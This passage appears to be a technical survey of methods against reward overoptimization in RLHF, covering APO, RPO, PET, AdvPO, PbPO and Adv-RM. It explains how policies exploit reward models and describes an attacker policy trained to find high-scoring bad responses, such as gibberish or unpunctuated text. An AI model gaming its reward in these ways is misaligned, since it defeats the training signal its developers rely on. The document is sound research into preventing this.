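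5. The policy trains for one pass over the scored responses.

The last step can use any method that learns from scored responses, and Cheng and colleagues tried three. Best-of-n fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring of the four responses. RRHF, a ranking method, does the same and adds a loss whenever the policy gives a lower-scoring response a higher log-probability than a higher-scoring one. DPO usually trains the policy on human comparisons, but here the reward model's scores determine which responses count as preferred.

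All three learn from responses that the policy generated before the update. Cheng and colleagues avoided PPO, which samples throughout training, because they found it too inefficient for their computing budget. Their experiments are therefore a mild test of overoptimization. By the standard formula for best-of-n sampling, a policy that perfectly imitated the best of four responses would move only about 0.64 (ln 4 − 3/4) in KL divergence per round. It would also learn only from responses it could already produce fairly often, whereas a long PPO run can drift towards responses that were initially very rare.

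The policy's KL divergence is also limited less strictly in practice than in theory. The losses for best-of-n fine-tuning and RRHF contain no KL penalty, so only the short training and small learning rates keep the policy close to its starting point.

Only best-of-n fine-tuning went through three rounds. RRHF and DPO had one, so in those runs the reward model trained against samples from the initial policy and was not retrained after the policy changed. Any benefit in the one-round runs shows that golden–sample pairs are useful training data for a reward model, but not that continuing the game helps.

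### Data and golden responses

The experiments used the Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), in which each prompt is a conversation with an AI assistant and labellers chose the better of two replies. After removing prompts with identical replies or tied scores, Cheng and colleagues had about 86,000 training prompts, split almost evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness. They randomly assigned 20,000 to the reward model and 66,000 to the policy. The policy used only the prompts from its share, not the human choices, so 10,000 of those choices could serve as a validation set for the reward models. A separate test set had about 4,700 pairs.

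The policies started from either Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, or a LLaMA-2 model that the team fine-tuned on the same data. The reward models started from LLaMA-7B. The training command that the team released on GitHub (as Linear95) gives the golden–sample pairs a weight of 0.1 relative to the human comparisons, which matches β₂ = 10.

Human-written golden responses were too expensive, so the team used GPT-4 to generate them, giving it each conversation with an instruction to be helpful and harmless. Many HH prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers, and about 5,000 requests failed because they violated OpenAI's content policy. For each of these, the team randomly chose one of three refusals it had written. When GPT-4 gave only a brief refusal, the team asked it "why?" to get a fuller one. Another 1,700 prompts still had no reply, so the team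 used the better of the two recorded HH responses.

The three stock refusals make up about a quarter of the golden set, and each is the preferred response in thousands of training pairs. A reward model could learn to recognize their wording instead of learning what makes a refusal good. Alpaca would rarely produce that wording by chance, which limits how far best-of-n fine-tuning could exploit this, but a method that explores more widely might find the wording.

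### Reward-model accuracy

Reward models trained with golden–sample pairs agreed with labellers more often than the baseline, which trained only on the 20,000 human comparisons:

| Reward model | Source of policy samples | Test accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 63.04% | 63.18% | 0.019 |
| Round 1 | Initial policy | 66.73% | 65.97% | 0.033 |
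| Round 2 | Policy after one round | 67.07% | 66.26% | 0.025 |
| Round 3 | Policy after two rounds | 67.56% | 66.74% | 0.031 |

Calibration error measures how closely predicted probabilities match labellers' choices. To calculate it, Cheng and colleagues grouped the test pairs by predicted probability, found the gap in each group between the average prediction and the share of pairs where labellers agreed, and averaged the gaps. The baseline's predictions were off by about 2 percentage points, and the round-3 model's by about 3.

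The 4.5-point gain in accuracy from the golden–sample pairs is substantial. A reward model trained on all 86,000 human comparisons reached 72.34%, so the gain is about half of what 66,000 more human comparisons added. But 3.7 of the 4.5 points came in the first round, before the policy had trained at all, so most of the gain can't have come from the reward model adapting to changes in the policy. The most likely source is GPT-4, whose roughly 13,000 answers gave the reward model examples of good responses that the baseline never saw.

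Only the later rounds, which added 0.8 points of accuracy, can provide evidence of adaptation. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount on the validation set, which makes pure chance less likely, but the standard error of a single accuracy figure on 4,700 pairs is about 0.7 points. In the first version of the work, where each round's reward model started from the baseline instead of from LLaMA-7B, accuracy did not rise after the first round (64.17%, 63.95% and 64.04% over the three rounds).

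The control experiment is also weaker than it appears. Cheng and colleagues continued training the baseline on the human comparisons alone, and its test accuracy reached only 63.53%. They cite the gap between this and APO's accuracy as evidence for the golden–sample pairs. However, the control started from the finished baseline, and the first version of the paper gives it one hundredth of the usual learning rate, so it could change little. The matching reward model trained with golden–sample pairs also started from the baseline, and it reached 64.17%. The fair comparison is between these two models, which differ by 0.64 points on the test set and 1.04 on the validation set.

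The model with 66.73% accuracy should be compared with the 63.04% baseline, since both started from LLaMA-7B. That comparison has a different flaw, because the baseline trained on one fifth as many pairs. A better control would train on the human comparisons plus the same GPT-4 answers, paired with responses from a model other than the policy. If this control were as accurate, samples from the current policy would not be essential.

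The control's calibration error rose to 0.041, even though its training included no pairs that treated a golden response as a certain winner. Such pairs could make a reward model overconfident, but they may not be the only cause of the calibration errors, since repeated training on the same comparisons can evidently have this effect too.

### What the accuracy test leaves out

APO is meant to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. The test pairs come from HH, whose responses were written before Alpaca and GPT-4 were released. Higher accuracy on these pairs shows that the reward model learned something about human preferences that applies beyond its training data. But it is weak evidence of how well the model ranks new policy samples, on which Ackermann and colleagues found that a fixed reward model loses accuracy.

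The policy update depends on how the reward model ranks four responses from the same policy, but the golden–sample pairs never compare two policy samples. They train the reward model on how GPT-4's answers differ from the policy's, which helps only if the same features separate the policy's better answers from its worse ones. Accuracy and completeness probably do, but length and habitual phrasing may not, and these are often the easiest differences to learn.

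A direct test of APO's main claim would need to collect human preferences between pairs of samples from each round's policy, then check how well the old and new reward models predict them. Policies trained with APO scored higher than their baselines in most comparisons, which is indirect evidence that the reward model's ranking improved.

### When the golden response is not better

The assumption that the golden response is better will usually be right when a GPT-4 answer is compared with one from a seven-billion-parameter policy, but it will be wrong more often as the policy improves. Some labels may be wrong from the start, because a thoughtful refusal from Alpaca is labeled worse than a stock refusal, and a good answer is labeled worse than a mediocre HH response.

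The golden–sample pairs cannot reveal these mistakes. If the reward model trained on them alone, with unlimited data and capacity, the reward that minimized the loss would be:

r(x, y) = log( P_gold(y|x) / π(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

P_gold(y|x) is the probability that GPT-4, the source of golden responses, produces y. If GPT-4 gives a response twice as often as the policy, that response gets a bonus of ln 2, or 0.69, whether it is good or bad. An excellent response gets a very low score if the policy produces it but GPT-4 almost never does. If the policy matches GPT-4 exactly, all responses to a prompt score the same, and the false labels cancel out. The false labels are most harmful when the policy becomes better than GPT-4 by answering differently.

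Human comparisons are the only protection against this. In the earlier example with G and S, a weight of β₂ = 10 gives the wrong ranking only when between 50% and 55% of labellers prefer the policy's response. If 70% prefer it, the reward model predicts 64% and still ranks it first. The distortion is small, but the example assumes that labellers compared those two responses. In the experiments, labellers had not compared GPT-4's or Alpaca's answers, so the protection depended on how well the reward model generalized from other responses. Where it generalizes poorly, nothing corrects the assumed labels. The human comparisons did have some influence, since Cheng and colleagues found that the reward model was too inaccurate to use without them.

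Human-written golden responses would not solve the problem. People usually preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' trained policy to human-written ones. If those human summaries had been the golden responses, most of the assumed labels would have been wrong by the end of training. Using GPT-4 made the assumption safer because it was far stronger than the policies in the experiment. Developers training the strongest model available have no stronger model to supply golden responses.

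One could stop adding golden–sample pairs once the policy's responses are as good as the golden ones, reduce the pairs' weight, or have people check some of the pairs each round. Each option requires measuring how the policy compares with the golden responses, and the reward model can't do this because it is trained to prefer the golden ones. A few hundred human judgments per round might be enough, but APO would then need new labels.

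### Stated limits and later work

Cheng and colleagues tested APO only with offline methods and acknowledge that PPO results would strengthen the evidence. They also list the lack of human-written golden responses as a limitation. They caution that APO cannot guarantee a policy that never produces harmful responses, and that the effect of violent and abusive material in the training data is unclear.

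No independent replication of APO seems to have appeared. Later work has mostly used games for other purposes. *Indirect Online Preference Optimization via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper that cites APO, sets a main policy against an adversary to reduce the bias that arises when language models generate their own preference data. *GAPO*, also from 2025, is closer to APO's design. It combines GAN-style training with a reward model that reads text but does not generate it, and applies the method to instructions with detailed constraints. Kang and Oh give a bound on how many comparisons such a game needs, which APO lacks, but their bound is for a different algorithm.

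*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) replaces the reward model as the policy's opponent with an adversarial language model. The adversary writes prompts on which the policy's responses score poorly, with a bonus for variety, and the policy learns to answer them better. Both models train with PPO, and a KL penalty keeps each close to its version from the previous round. The adversary can expose the policy's weak answers, but a response that the reward model wrongly scores highly counts as a success for the policy in both models' training.

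## Solving the game without alternating updates of two models

APO trains its two models in turn, so each learns against a version of the other that is about to change. Three later methods avoid this by solving one side of the game exactly. Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), from Liu and colleagues, uses a formula for the best policy against any reward model, which turns the game into a single loss. Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), from Xu and colleagues, uses best-of-n sampling as the policy, so only the reward model needs training during the game. Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO) limits the reward model's errors to a region where a formula gives the worst case, so only the policy needs training.

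### RPO: a single loss for the policy

Liu and colleagues start from the max-min objective with a KL penalty of weight β, and simplify it in four steps:

1. **Exchange the order.** If the class of reward models meets the conditions given earlier, the reward model can move first without changing the solution. The problem becomes: min over r, max over π: S(π, r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · L(r).
2. **Solve for the policy.** For a given r, the best policy is π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Its average reward minus the penalty equals the average of β · log Z(x).
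3. **Substitute.** Only the reward model remains. It minimizes the average of β · log Z(x) − r(x, y′) over reference responses y′, plus λ · L(r).
4. **Write the reward in terms of the policy.** Rearranging the formula in step 2 gives r(x, y′) = β · log(π_r(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) + β · log Z(x). The two log Z terms cancel, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

After dropping a constant and dividing by λ, the loss is:

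RPO loss = DPO loss + (β/λ) · average of −log π(y′|x)

The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the reference responses, so RPO combines DPO with imitation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had already combined the two losses. Their contribution is to show that the imitation term has the same effect as an adversarial reward model.

The game is about the policy's own samples, but the final loss needs none because step 2 removes them. If the score of a response rises slightly, β · log Z(x) rises by that amount times the probability that the policy produces the response. Minimizing β · log Z(x) therefore pushes down hardest on the scores of the policy's most common responses, just as sampling from the policy would. In the final loss, the same pressure arises because probabilities add up to one, so making a reference response more likely makes other responses less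 likely.

In the earlier example with three responses, labellers preferred A to B three times out of four and never saw C. Suppose that the reference policy produces A and B equally often, that A is the reference response, and that β = 1. The DPO loss alone makes A three times as likely as B but doesn't determine C's share. Adding the imitation term reduces C's share to zero for any finite λ, because the DPO loss doesn't depend on that share. A's share is then 77.3% for λ = 10 and 75.1% for λ = 200. A weak imitation term thus determines what the comparisons leave open, while barely changing the preferences they do determine. It eliminates C even if C is excellent, which is the over-pessimism described earlier.

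Liu and colleagues explain the difference from DPO through the gradients. A DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. Changing β changes the size of each comparison's update but not its direction. DPO can also reduce its loss while both responses become less likely, if the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability can go to responses that nobody compared. The imitation term changes the direction of the update because it raises the preferred response's log-probability without lowering the rejected one's.

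The experiments used the preferred responses as references and set 1/λ to 0.005. At that setting, the imitation term adds only 1% to the upward push on a preferred response when the model rates both responses as equally likely to win. It adds 10% when the model gives the preferred response a 95% chance of winning, because the DPO push is weaker at that point. Even with such a small imitation term, the log-probability of preferred responses stayed notably higher than under DPO.

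The theorem is of little help in choosing λ. For 60,000 comparisons, about the size of one of the two datasets, and H = 10, it gives λ ≈ 220 if rewards range from 0 to 1 and λ ≈ 350,000 if they range from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues chose λ = 200 by testing on held-out prompts. They also used this value for a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons, although in the theorem λ grows with the square root of the number of comparisons.

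RPO is simple, but it has limitations. Step 2 needs the KL penalty because without it the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring response, and nobody could recover the reward from the policy. Step 1 needs a class of reward models that neural networks do not generally form, so for a language model the single loss is only loosely equivalent to the game. RPO also produces no separate reward model to score new responses or guide a later PPO run.

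*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) presents SPAC, another offline method. Xu and colleagues group it with RPO among the provably robust methods that build on DPO and therefore need a KL penalty. After three rounds of SPAC, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 64.5 on six standard benchmarks, compared with 62.0 after DPO.

### PET: best-of-n sampling as the policy

Xu and colleagues wanted to keep an explicit reward model and drop the KL penalty. They cite earlier adversarial methods as the basis for their approach, including relative pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and a 2025 paper by Gupta and colleagues on pessimism against "preference hacking". Training a policy to convergence after every change to the reward model would be far too slow. Best-of-n sampling avoids this training because changing the reward model immediately gives a new policy.

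PET is limited to best-of-n policies with the same base model and n, so they differ only in the reward model used to choose the response. By Proposition 2.1 of Xu and colleagues, the best of these policies against a given reward model r₀ is the one that uses r₀ itself to choose.

The proof compares the policies draw by draw, which works because the base model and n are fixed, so every policy chooses from the same distribution of n responses. Suppose r₀ scores the three responses in one draw 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. Choosing with r₀ returns the response scored 2.0, and no other reward model can select a response from that draw that r₀ scores higher. This holds for every draw and therefore for the average.

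The inner maximization then needs no training, and the game becomes a minimization over the reward model:

min over r:  average of the highest score among n samples − average score of reference responses + λ · L(r)

The gradient of this objective is also simple. A tiny change in the scores doesn't change which of the n responses wins, unless two are tied, so the gradient of the highest score is just the gradient of the winning response's score. There is therefore no need to estimate how the sampling policy changes with the reward model, which would be hard. If the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, the objective is convex, so gradient descent can find its lowest point. This isn't guaranteed if the reward model is a neural network.

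Training starts from an ordinary fitted reward model. In the experiments on Reddit summaries, where every model had about one billion parameters, each update went as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and recorded comparisons.
2. For each prompt, draw 64 summaries from the SFT model at temperature 0.7, and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Draw a reference summary from the same SFT model at temperature 0.1, which makes the output less random.
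4. Compute the score of the kept summary minus the score of the reference summary, and add 10 times the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons.
5. Take one gradient step on the reward model to reduce this total.

PET made one pass through the data with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the rate later used for PPO. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting reward model fitted the comparisons as well as the original did, and they take this as evidence that it is the most pessimistic of the reward models that fit well. But the fit shows only that PET did not make the reward model agree less with the labellers' choices. A reward model that had barely changed during training would also fit well, so the claim needs evidence that training had reached the minimum.

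The procedure then freezes the reward model and trains a policy on it, either by best-of-n sampling again or by PPO without a KL penalty. PET therefore plays the game only before this stage, against simulated policies, and does not update the reward model if PPO finds a new weakness.

The weakest point in the argument is whether the preparation carries over to PPO. By the standard formula, a best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the model it samples from, whereas the PPO policy trained without a penalty ended at 114 from the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling would need roughly 10⁵⁰ draws to move that far. The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers only best-of-n policies, so it does not apply to the PPO stage. PET may still help there if lowering the scores of the best of 64 samples also lowers the scores of more extreme responses with the same faults. Whether it does depends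 on how the reward model generalizes, which only experiments can test.

### AdvPO: a formula for the worst reward model

AdvPO takes the opposite approach to PET, solving for the reward model and training the policy. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Most of a reward model's network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers e(x, y), called an embedding, and the last layer multiplies these numbers by weights w and adds them up. The embedding draws on what the language model learned in pretraining, while the weights come only from the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the embedding as reliable and look for errors in the weights.

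They first estimate how uncertain each score is:

U(x, y) = b · √( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) )

The matrix M is the sum of e eᵀ over all the responses in the comparison data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. U is small for a response whose embedding points in a direction common in the data, and large for an unfamiliar one. b sets the size of the region of plausible weights around the fitted ones, and grows with the required confidence level. Since M⁻¹ can be computed once, before policy training, the estimate adds little computation.

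The policy then plays against the worst weights in that region. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's samples minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The relative score under weights w is the product of w and g, and its lowest value has a formula:

lowest relative score = fitted relative score − b · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

PPO maximizes this quantity minus the usual KL penalty. The worst-case weights change with the policy, but they can be computed from the formula, so there is no opponent to train.

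Suppose an embedding has two features, each with a fitted weight of 1. Let b be 1 and let M be diagonal, with entries 100 for the well-covered feature and 1 for the poorly covered one. If the policy raises the well-covered feature by 1 relative to the references, it gains 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it raises the poorly covered feature by 1, it gains 1 − 1 = 0. Under the fitted reward model alone, either change would gain 1.

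#### Why the penalty applies to averages

Earlier uncertainty methods, such as the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, lower the score of each response separately. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than such penalties, because it applies the same reward model to all the samples. Suppose one sample is 1 above the references on the poorly covered feature and another is 1 below. Penalizing each sample separately lowers the average score by 1 point. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because g is zero for that feature. A weight that underrates one sample overrates the other by the same amount.

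The references also help to prevent over-pessimism by limiting the penalty to differences between the samples and the references. Without them, the formula would penalize the average embedding of the samples even where it matched that of good human answers. Zhang and colleagues show that the references pull the policy towards themselves, which is useful as long as the references are reasonably good on average.

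#### What the region leaves out

The theorem behind U assumes an infinitely wide network, a common idealization in neural network theory. Zhang and colleagues also tested U directly, using a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters and a proxy with seven billion. They saved samples every 10 steps of PPO and found that U rose as the gap between the two rewards widened. An ensemble of three reward models with three billion parameters each, roughly the proxy's size in total, tracked the gap less well on Reddit summaries, and enlarging it to five models did not fix this.

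AdvPO can't correct errors in the embedding. If a true answer and a confidently worded false one have nearly the same embedding, every choice of weights gives them nearly the same score, so using the worst-case score doesn't penalize the false answer more. PET can retrain the whole reward model and could in principle separate the two, if the comparisons contain evidence that distinguishes them.

Another problem is that M adds up the embeddings of individual responses, but comparisons only provide information about differences within pairs. If every compared response were polite, politeness would count as well covered in M, even though no comparison would show how much labellers value it. The penalty would then be too small for a policy that became rude or excessively polite.

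AdvPO's policy is trained against the exact worst case within its region at every step, while APO's reward model only approximates the worst case and then stays fixed for a whole round. This difference matters more than the order of the max and min, since the two orders can give the same policy under Liu and colleagues' conditions. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the importance of the order when they criticize APO for training its policy on the current estimated reward and argue that a max-min objective is safer than APO's min-max one.

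### Confidence sets and penalties

AdvPO's region is a confidence set, a set of reward models that probably contains the true one. AdvPO can search this set with a formula because it is an ellipsoid of weights on fixed features. The more general set described earlier contains all reward models that fit the comparisons almost as well as possible, and it can't be searched with such a formula when the reward models are neural networks.

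Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, uses the general kind of set in theory and combines it with new labels. The method, PbPO, runs in episodes, and the policy from the previous episode serves as the reference policy. Each episode has two parts:

1. A second policy, called the enhancer, learns to produce responses that differ from the reference policy's in directions that earlier comparisons cover poorly. GPT-4 compares its responses with the reference policy's, and the results join the data.
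2. The main policy maximizes its relative score under the worst reward model in the confidence set, which the new comparisons have reduced.

PbPO therefore collects data where uncertainty is high and avoids uncertainty when it updates the main policy. As in Dann and colleagues' approach, new labels show whether an unfamiliar response is good. These labels remove the over-pessimism that offline methods can't avoid, provided GPT-4's judgments are a good substitute for people's. PbPO also measures coverage by the differences between paired responses, which avoids the problem with M in AdvPO.

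Jia proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, the total shortfall from the best policy over K episodes grows no faster than κ · d · √K, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor κ is large when reward differences can be large. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√K. No algorithm can do better than d · √K in general, so the bound is nearly the best possible. But guaranteeing a small shortfall takes on the order of d² comparisons, which is about 17 million for the 4,096 features in the last layer of a LLaMA-2 7B model, even before multiplying by κ². The main experiments used only 9,600 comparisons, in 300 episodes of 32.

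The version of PbPO in those experiments replaces the confidence set with a data-fit term, as in the general objective. It still alternates between the two models, taking several gradient steps on the reward model for each step on the policy. The alternation may have been avoidable, because Jia's reward model was a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. With fixed features, a formula like AdvPO's could approximate the worst case without an inner training loop.

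Kang and Oh's method, APPO, uses the penalty described earlier for departing from the fitted reward model instead of confidence sets. The penalty needs no labels, so APPO can use a large unlabelled dataset alongside a small set of comparisons. In a simpler variant, each iteration runs the current policy, finds the reward model with the lowest penalized relative score, and reweights each action's probability in proportion to the exponential of its estimated value.

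The main version of APPO needs no new runs of the policy. It replaces the reward model with a network that predicts an action's total future reward, and uses a learned model of how actions change the environment. It returns an average of the policies from all iterations rather than the last one, so the guarantee can hold even if the individual policies never converge. Kang and Oh tested APPO on continuous control tasks, not on language models, for which keeping a policy from every iteration would take a lot of storage.

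| Method | How it handles the worst case | Alternating training | KL penalty | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Formula for the policy, then one loss | No | Required | No |
| PET | Gradient steps against best-of-n sampling | No | None | No |
| AdvPO | Formula for the reward weights | No | Kept | No |
| PbPO, as tested | Gradient steps with a data-fit term | Yes | None in the objective | From GPT-4 |
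| APPO | Gradient steps with a penalty for leaving the fitted reward | Yes | None in the objective | No |

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) introduces pessimism without a game. It adapts random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The prediction error is small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a large error to encourage exploration, whereas this method uses it to make best-of-n sampling more pessimistic. The paper proves an improvement over ordinary best-of-n sampling, but in a simplified model that it describes as deliberately unrealistic.

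### Is a KL penalty still needed?

RPO and AdvPO keep a KL penalty, while Xu and colleagues argue that a pessimistic reward model makes it unnecessary and even harmful. Both sides agree that the penalty is not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues make this point about DPO, whose derivation already includes a KL penalty. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves the stronger result that a single comparison involving a poor response can lead DPO and related methods to a very bad policy, even when the data cover the good responses well. Staying close to the initial model does not prevent this. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports several runs with a KL penalty in which the learned reward and the true reward moved in opposite directions.

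The case against the penalty is that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of uncertainty. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes staying close to the data as a trivial special case of pessimism based on uncertainty. If the reference policy produces a bad response 10% of the time, a policy that always produces it is only 2.3 nats away in KL divergence. A policy can also be much further away without being any worse. Suppose that at 50 points in a response, the reference policy chooses evenly between two equally good wordings. A policy that always picks the same wording at each point is about 35 nats away, although its quality is unchanged. A penalty strong enough to prevent the first change would also prevent the second.

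Xu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than the extra KL term they also cite from Liu and colleagues' bound. That term is small, and a looser upper bound doesn't show that the policy is worse. With the pessimistic reward, PPO did better without the KL penalty than with it, while with the ordinary reward, removing the penalty ruined the policy. This shows that a policy can move far from the reference policy and remain good, at least on one summarization dataset with small models.

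The main argument for the penalty is mathematical, since it gives RPO its formula for the best policy and ensures that the policy found with the reward model moving first also solves the original max-min problem. PET avoids needing the formula by restricting the policy to best-of-n sampling, but this also limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-n sampling with a small n implicitly uses the same idea as a KL penalty. PET has no such limit only in its PPO stage, where its theorem no longer applies.

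A penalty also helps if the reward model is not pessimistic everywhere. PET trains the reward model on samples fairly close to the SFT model, and AdvPO's uncertainty estimate depends on embeddings that may be less informative for unusual text. Neither method can guarantee low scores for every bad response that a long PPO run might find. A pessimistic reward model reduces the need for a penalty, but the theory does not show that it eliminates that need.

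The size of the penalty may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' theorem sets β to 1/√N, which is about 0.004 for 65,000 comparisons. At that weight, the policy that ended 114 from the reference policy would lose less than half a point of reward. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their PPO runs with a penalty, and at that weight the same policy would lose 5.7 points. They compared this fairly strong penalty only with no penalty, so their results don't show whether a much weaker one would have protected the policy without limiting its improvement.

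## Training a separate policy to find the reward model's errors

PET and AdvPO can still miss some of the bad responses that a policy might find. To search for them directly, developers can train a second language model, the attacker policy, to write bad responses that the reward model scores highly. They then use those responses to correct the reward model before the main policy starts training.

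Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested a version of this before RLHF was in use for language models. They observed that a learning system can search for flaws in its reward function, while the reward function is static and cannot respond. They proposed, but did not test, making the reward function an agent too. It would look for situations that the system rates highly but a person labels as poor. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, and added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the system it checks.

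This proposal depends on human labels. An attacker can produce thousands of high-scoring responses, but the scores don't show which of them are bad. Later methods replace the human labeler with something cheaper, and most of their weaknesses come from that substitution.

### Adv-RM's attacker

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model instead of a person. Their method, Adv-RM, comes from NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The attacker looks for responses that the target reward model, r₁, scores highly and the second one, r₂, scores poorly. Its reward is:

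- r₁(x, y) − μ · r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) is above a threshold T(x)
- r₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

Both reward models' scores are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T(x) is the average r₁ score of the initial model's responses to the prompt. The weight μ was 8, 10 or 12 in the experiments, and C is a penalty large enough to make the second case worse than the first. The appendix gives C as −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the minus sign is presumably a mistake.

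Four invented responses show what each part does, with μ = 10, C = 25 and a threshold of 0:

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ − r₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, but r₁ is high | 1 | −3 | 4 | 31 |
| Good, and r₁ is higher than r₂ | 5 | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| Poor, and both scores are low | −5 | −5 | 0 | −30 |
| Poor, but both scores are high | 3 | 3 | 0 | −27 |

The two reward models' scores differ by the same amount for the first two responses, so rewarding the attacker for that difference alone would not favor the poor response. The large weight on r₂ gives the poor response a higher reward. Without the threshold, the third response would earn 45, and the attacker could succeed by writing text that both reward models score badly, even though such text exposes no error in r₁.

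The attacker starts from the initial model and trains with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues collect the attacker's responses throughout training and keep those that pass two tests. A response must score above the threshold on r₁, and its weighted disagreement must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the initial model's responses. If disagreement were normally distributed, about 2.5% of the initial model's responses would pass the second test.

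Each remaining response becomes the rejected response in a training pair. The preferred response comes from the initial model and has an above-average r₁ score that is still lower than the rejected response's score. Around 1,000 of these pairs are added to the original human comparisons, and a new reward model is trained from scratch on the combined data with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The attack is then repeated on the new reward model.

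Adv-RM assumes the labels on its preference pairs without checking them, as does APO. But APO marks every policy sample as worse than the golden response, whereas Adv-RM does this only for responses that an attacker has made to score as low as possible under r₂.

### When disagreement indicates low quality

Before building the training pairs, Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts quality. They trained two reward models on the same gold-labelled comparisons with different random seeds, and measured how the models' disagreement correlated with gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on samples from the initial model and −0.70 on samples from the attacker, where disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in gold reward.

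A simple model explains both numbers. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error, so r₁ = q + e₁ and r₂ = q + e₂. The difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂, which doesn't contain q. A good response with scores of 1.3 and 0.9 and a poor one with scores of −0.7 and −1.1 therefore show the same disagreement of 0.4. Unless the errors depend on quality, one can't use disagreement on ordinary samples to tell which response is better.

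The attacker changes this by finding responses with much lower r₂ scores than ordinary samples but r₁ scores in about the same range. Nearly all the variation in disagreement then comes from r₂, so a large disagreement usually means a very low r₂ score. Such a disagreement predicts low gold reward as long as r₂ scores these responses accurately.

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout policy training, as some ensemble methods do, adds noise. This is reasonable for the early stages, when the policy's responses resemble the initial model's. The objection is weaker later, because such penalties are meant for policies that have reached unfamiliar responses, where disagreement may well be large enough to be informative. Penalizing disagreement only above some threshold would avoid most of the noise.

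### How often the attacks worked

In the synthetic setting, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score, and the targets were 8-billion-parameter reward models. Under a strict test, an attack succeeded if the response scored above average on r₁ and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on gold reward. Adv-RM succeeded on more than 90% of prompts. The other methods, including replacing words with synonyms and rewriting the response in another style, never exceeded 3%.

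In one of these comparisons, which is particularly relevant to min-max games, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy against the reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Its responses had quirks such as excessive formatting, but they were often still good and rarely qualified as attacks.

The attack also worked on three of the highest-ranked reward models of the time, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the high-scoring response was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, compared with 13% to 24% for the other attacks. With only 50 cases per method, each figure could easily be off by ten points. Language-model judges gave less consistent results. For the 70-billion-parameter target, human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks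 may fool the language-model judges too. They also required a judge to prefer the same response in both orders, which would lower the figures further.

Each reward model had its own weakness. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion one to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. This helps Adv-RM because a second reward model can expose an error only if it does not make the same error.

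Removing parts of the method in the synthetic setting lowered the strict success rate as follows:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9% |
| Without filtering | 73.3% |
| Equal weights on r₁ and r₂ | 16.4% |
| Without the threshold on r₁ | 0% |

Without filtering, about a quarter of the responses would fail the strict test. Some of these would still be worse than the response paired with them, so fewer than a quarter of the labels would be wrong. The weight and the threshold matter much more, as the invented responses above illustrate.

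### What retraining changed

The evidence on retraining is narrower than the evidence on attacks. Bukharin and colleagues attacked the three large reward models but retrained only models with eight billion parameters. The retrained models became harder to attack with each round of retraining, and the attack no longer worked after two rounds. The policies trained on them also stopped improving after two rounds.

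The best final policy came from about 1,000 pairs, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's responses are too similar, so a reward model trained on many of them overfits. This fits the weaknesses they found. For example, once a reward model has learned to penalize missing punctuation, it learns little more about quality from another thousand unpunctuated answers.

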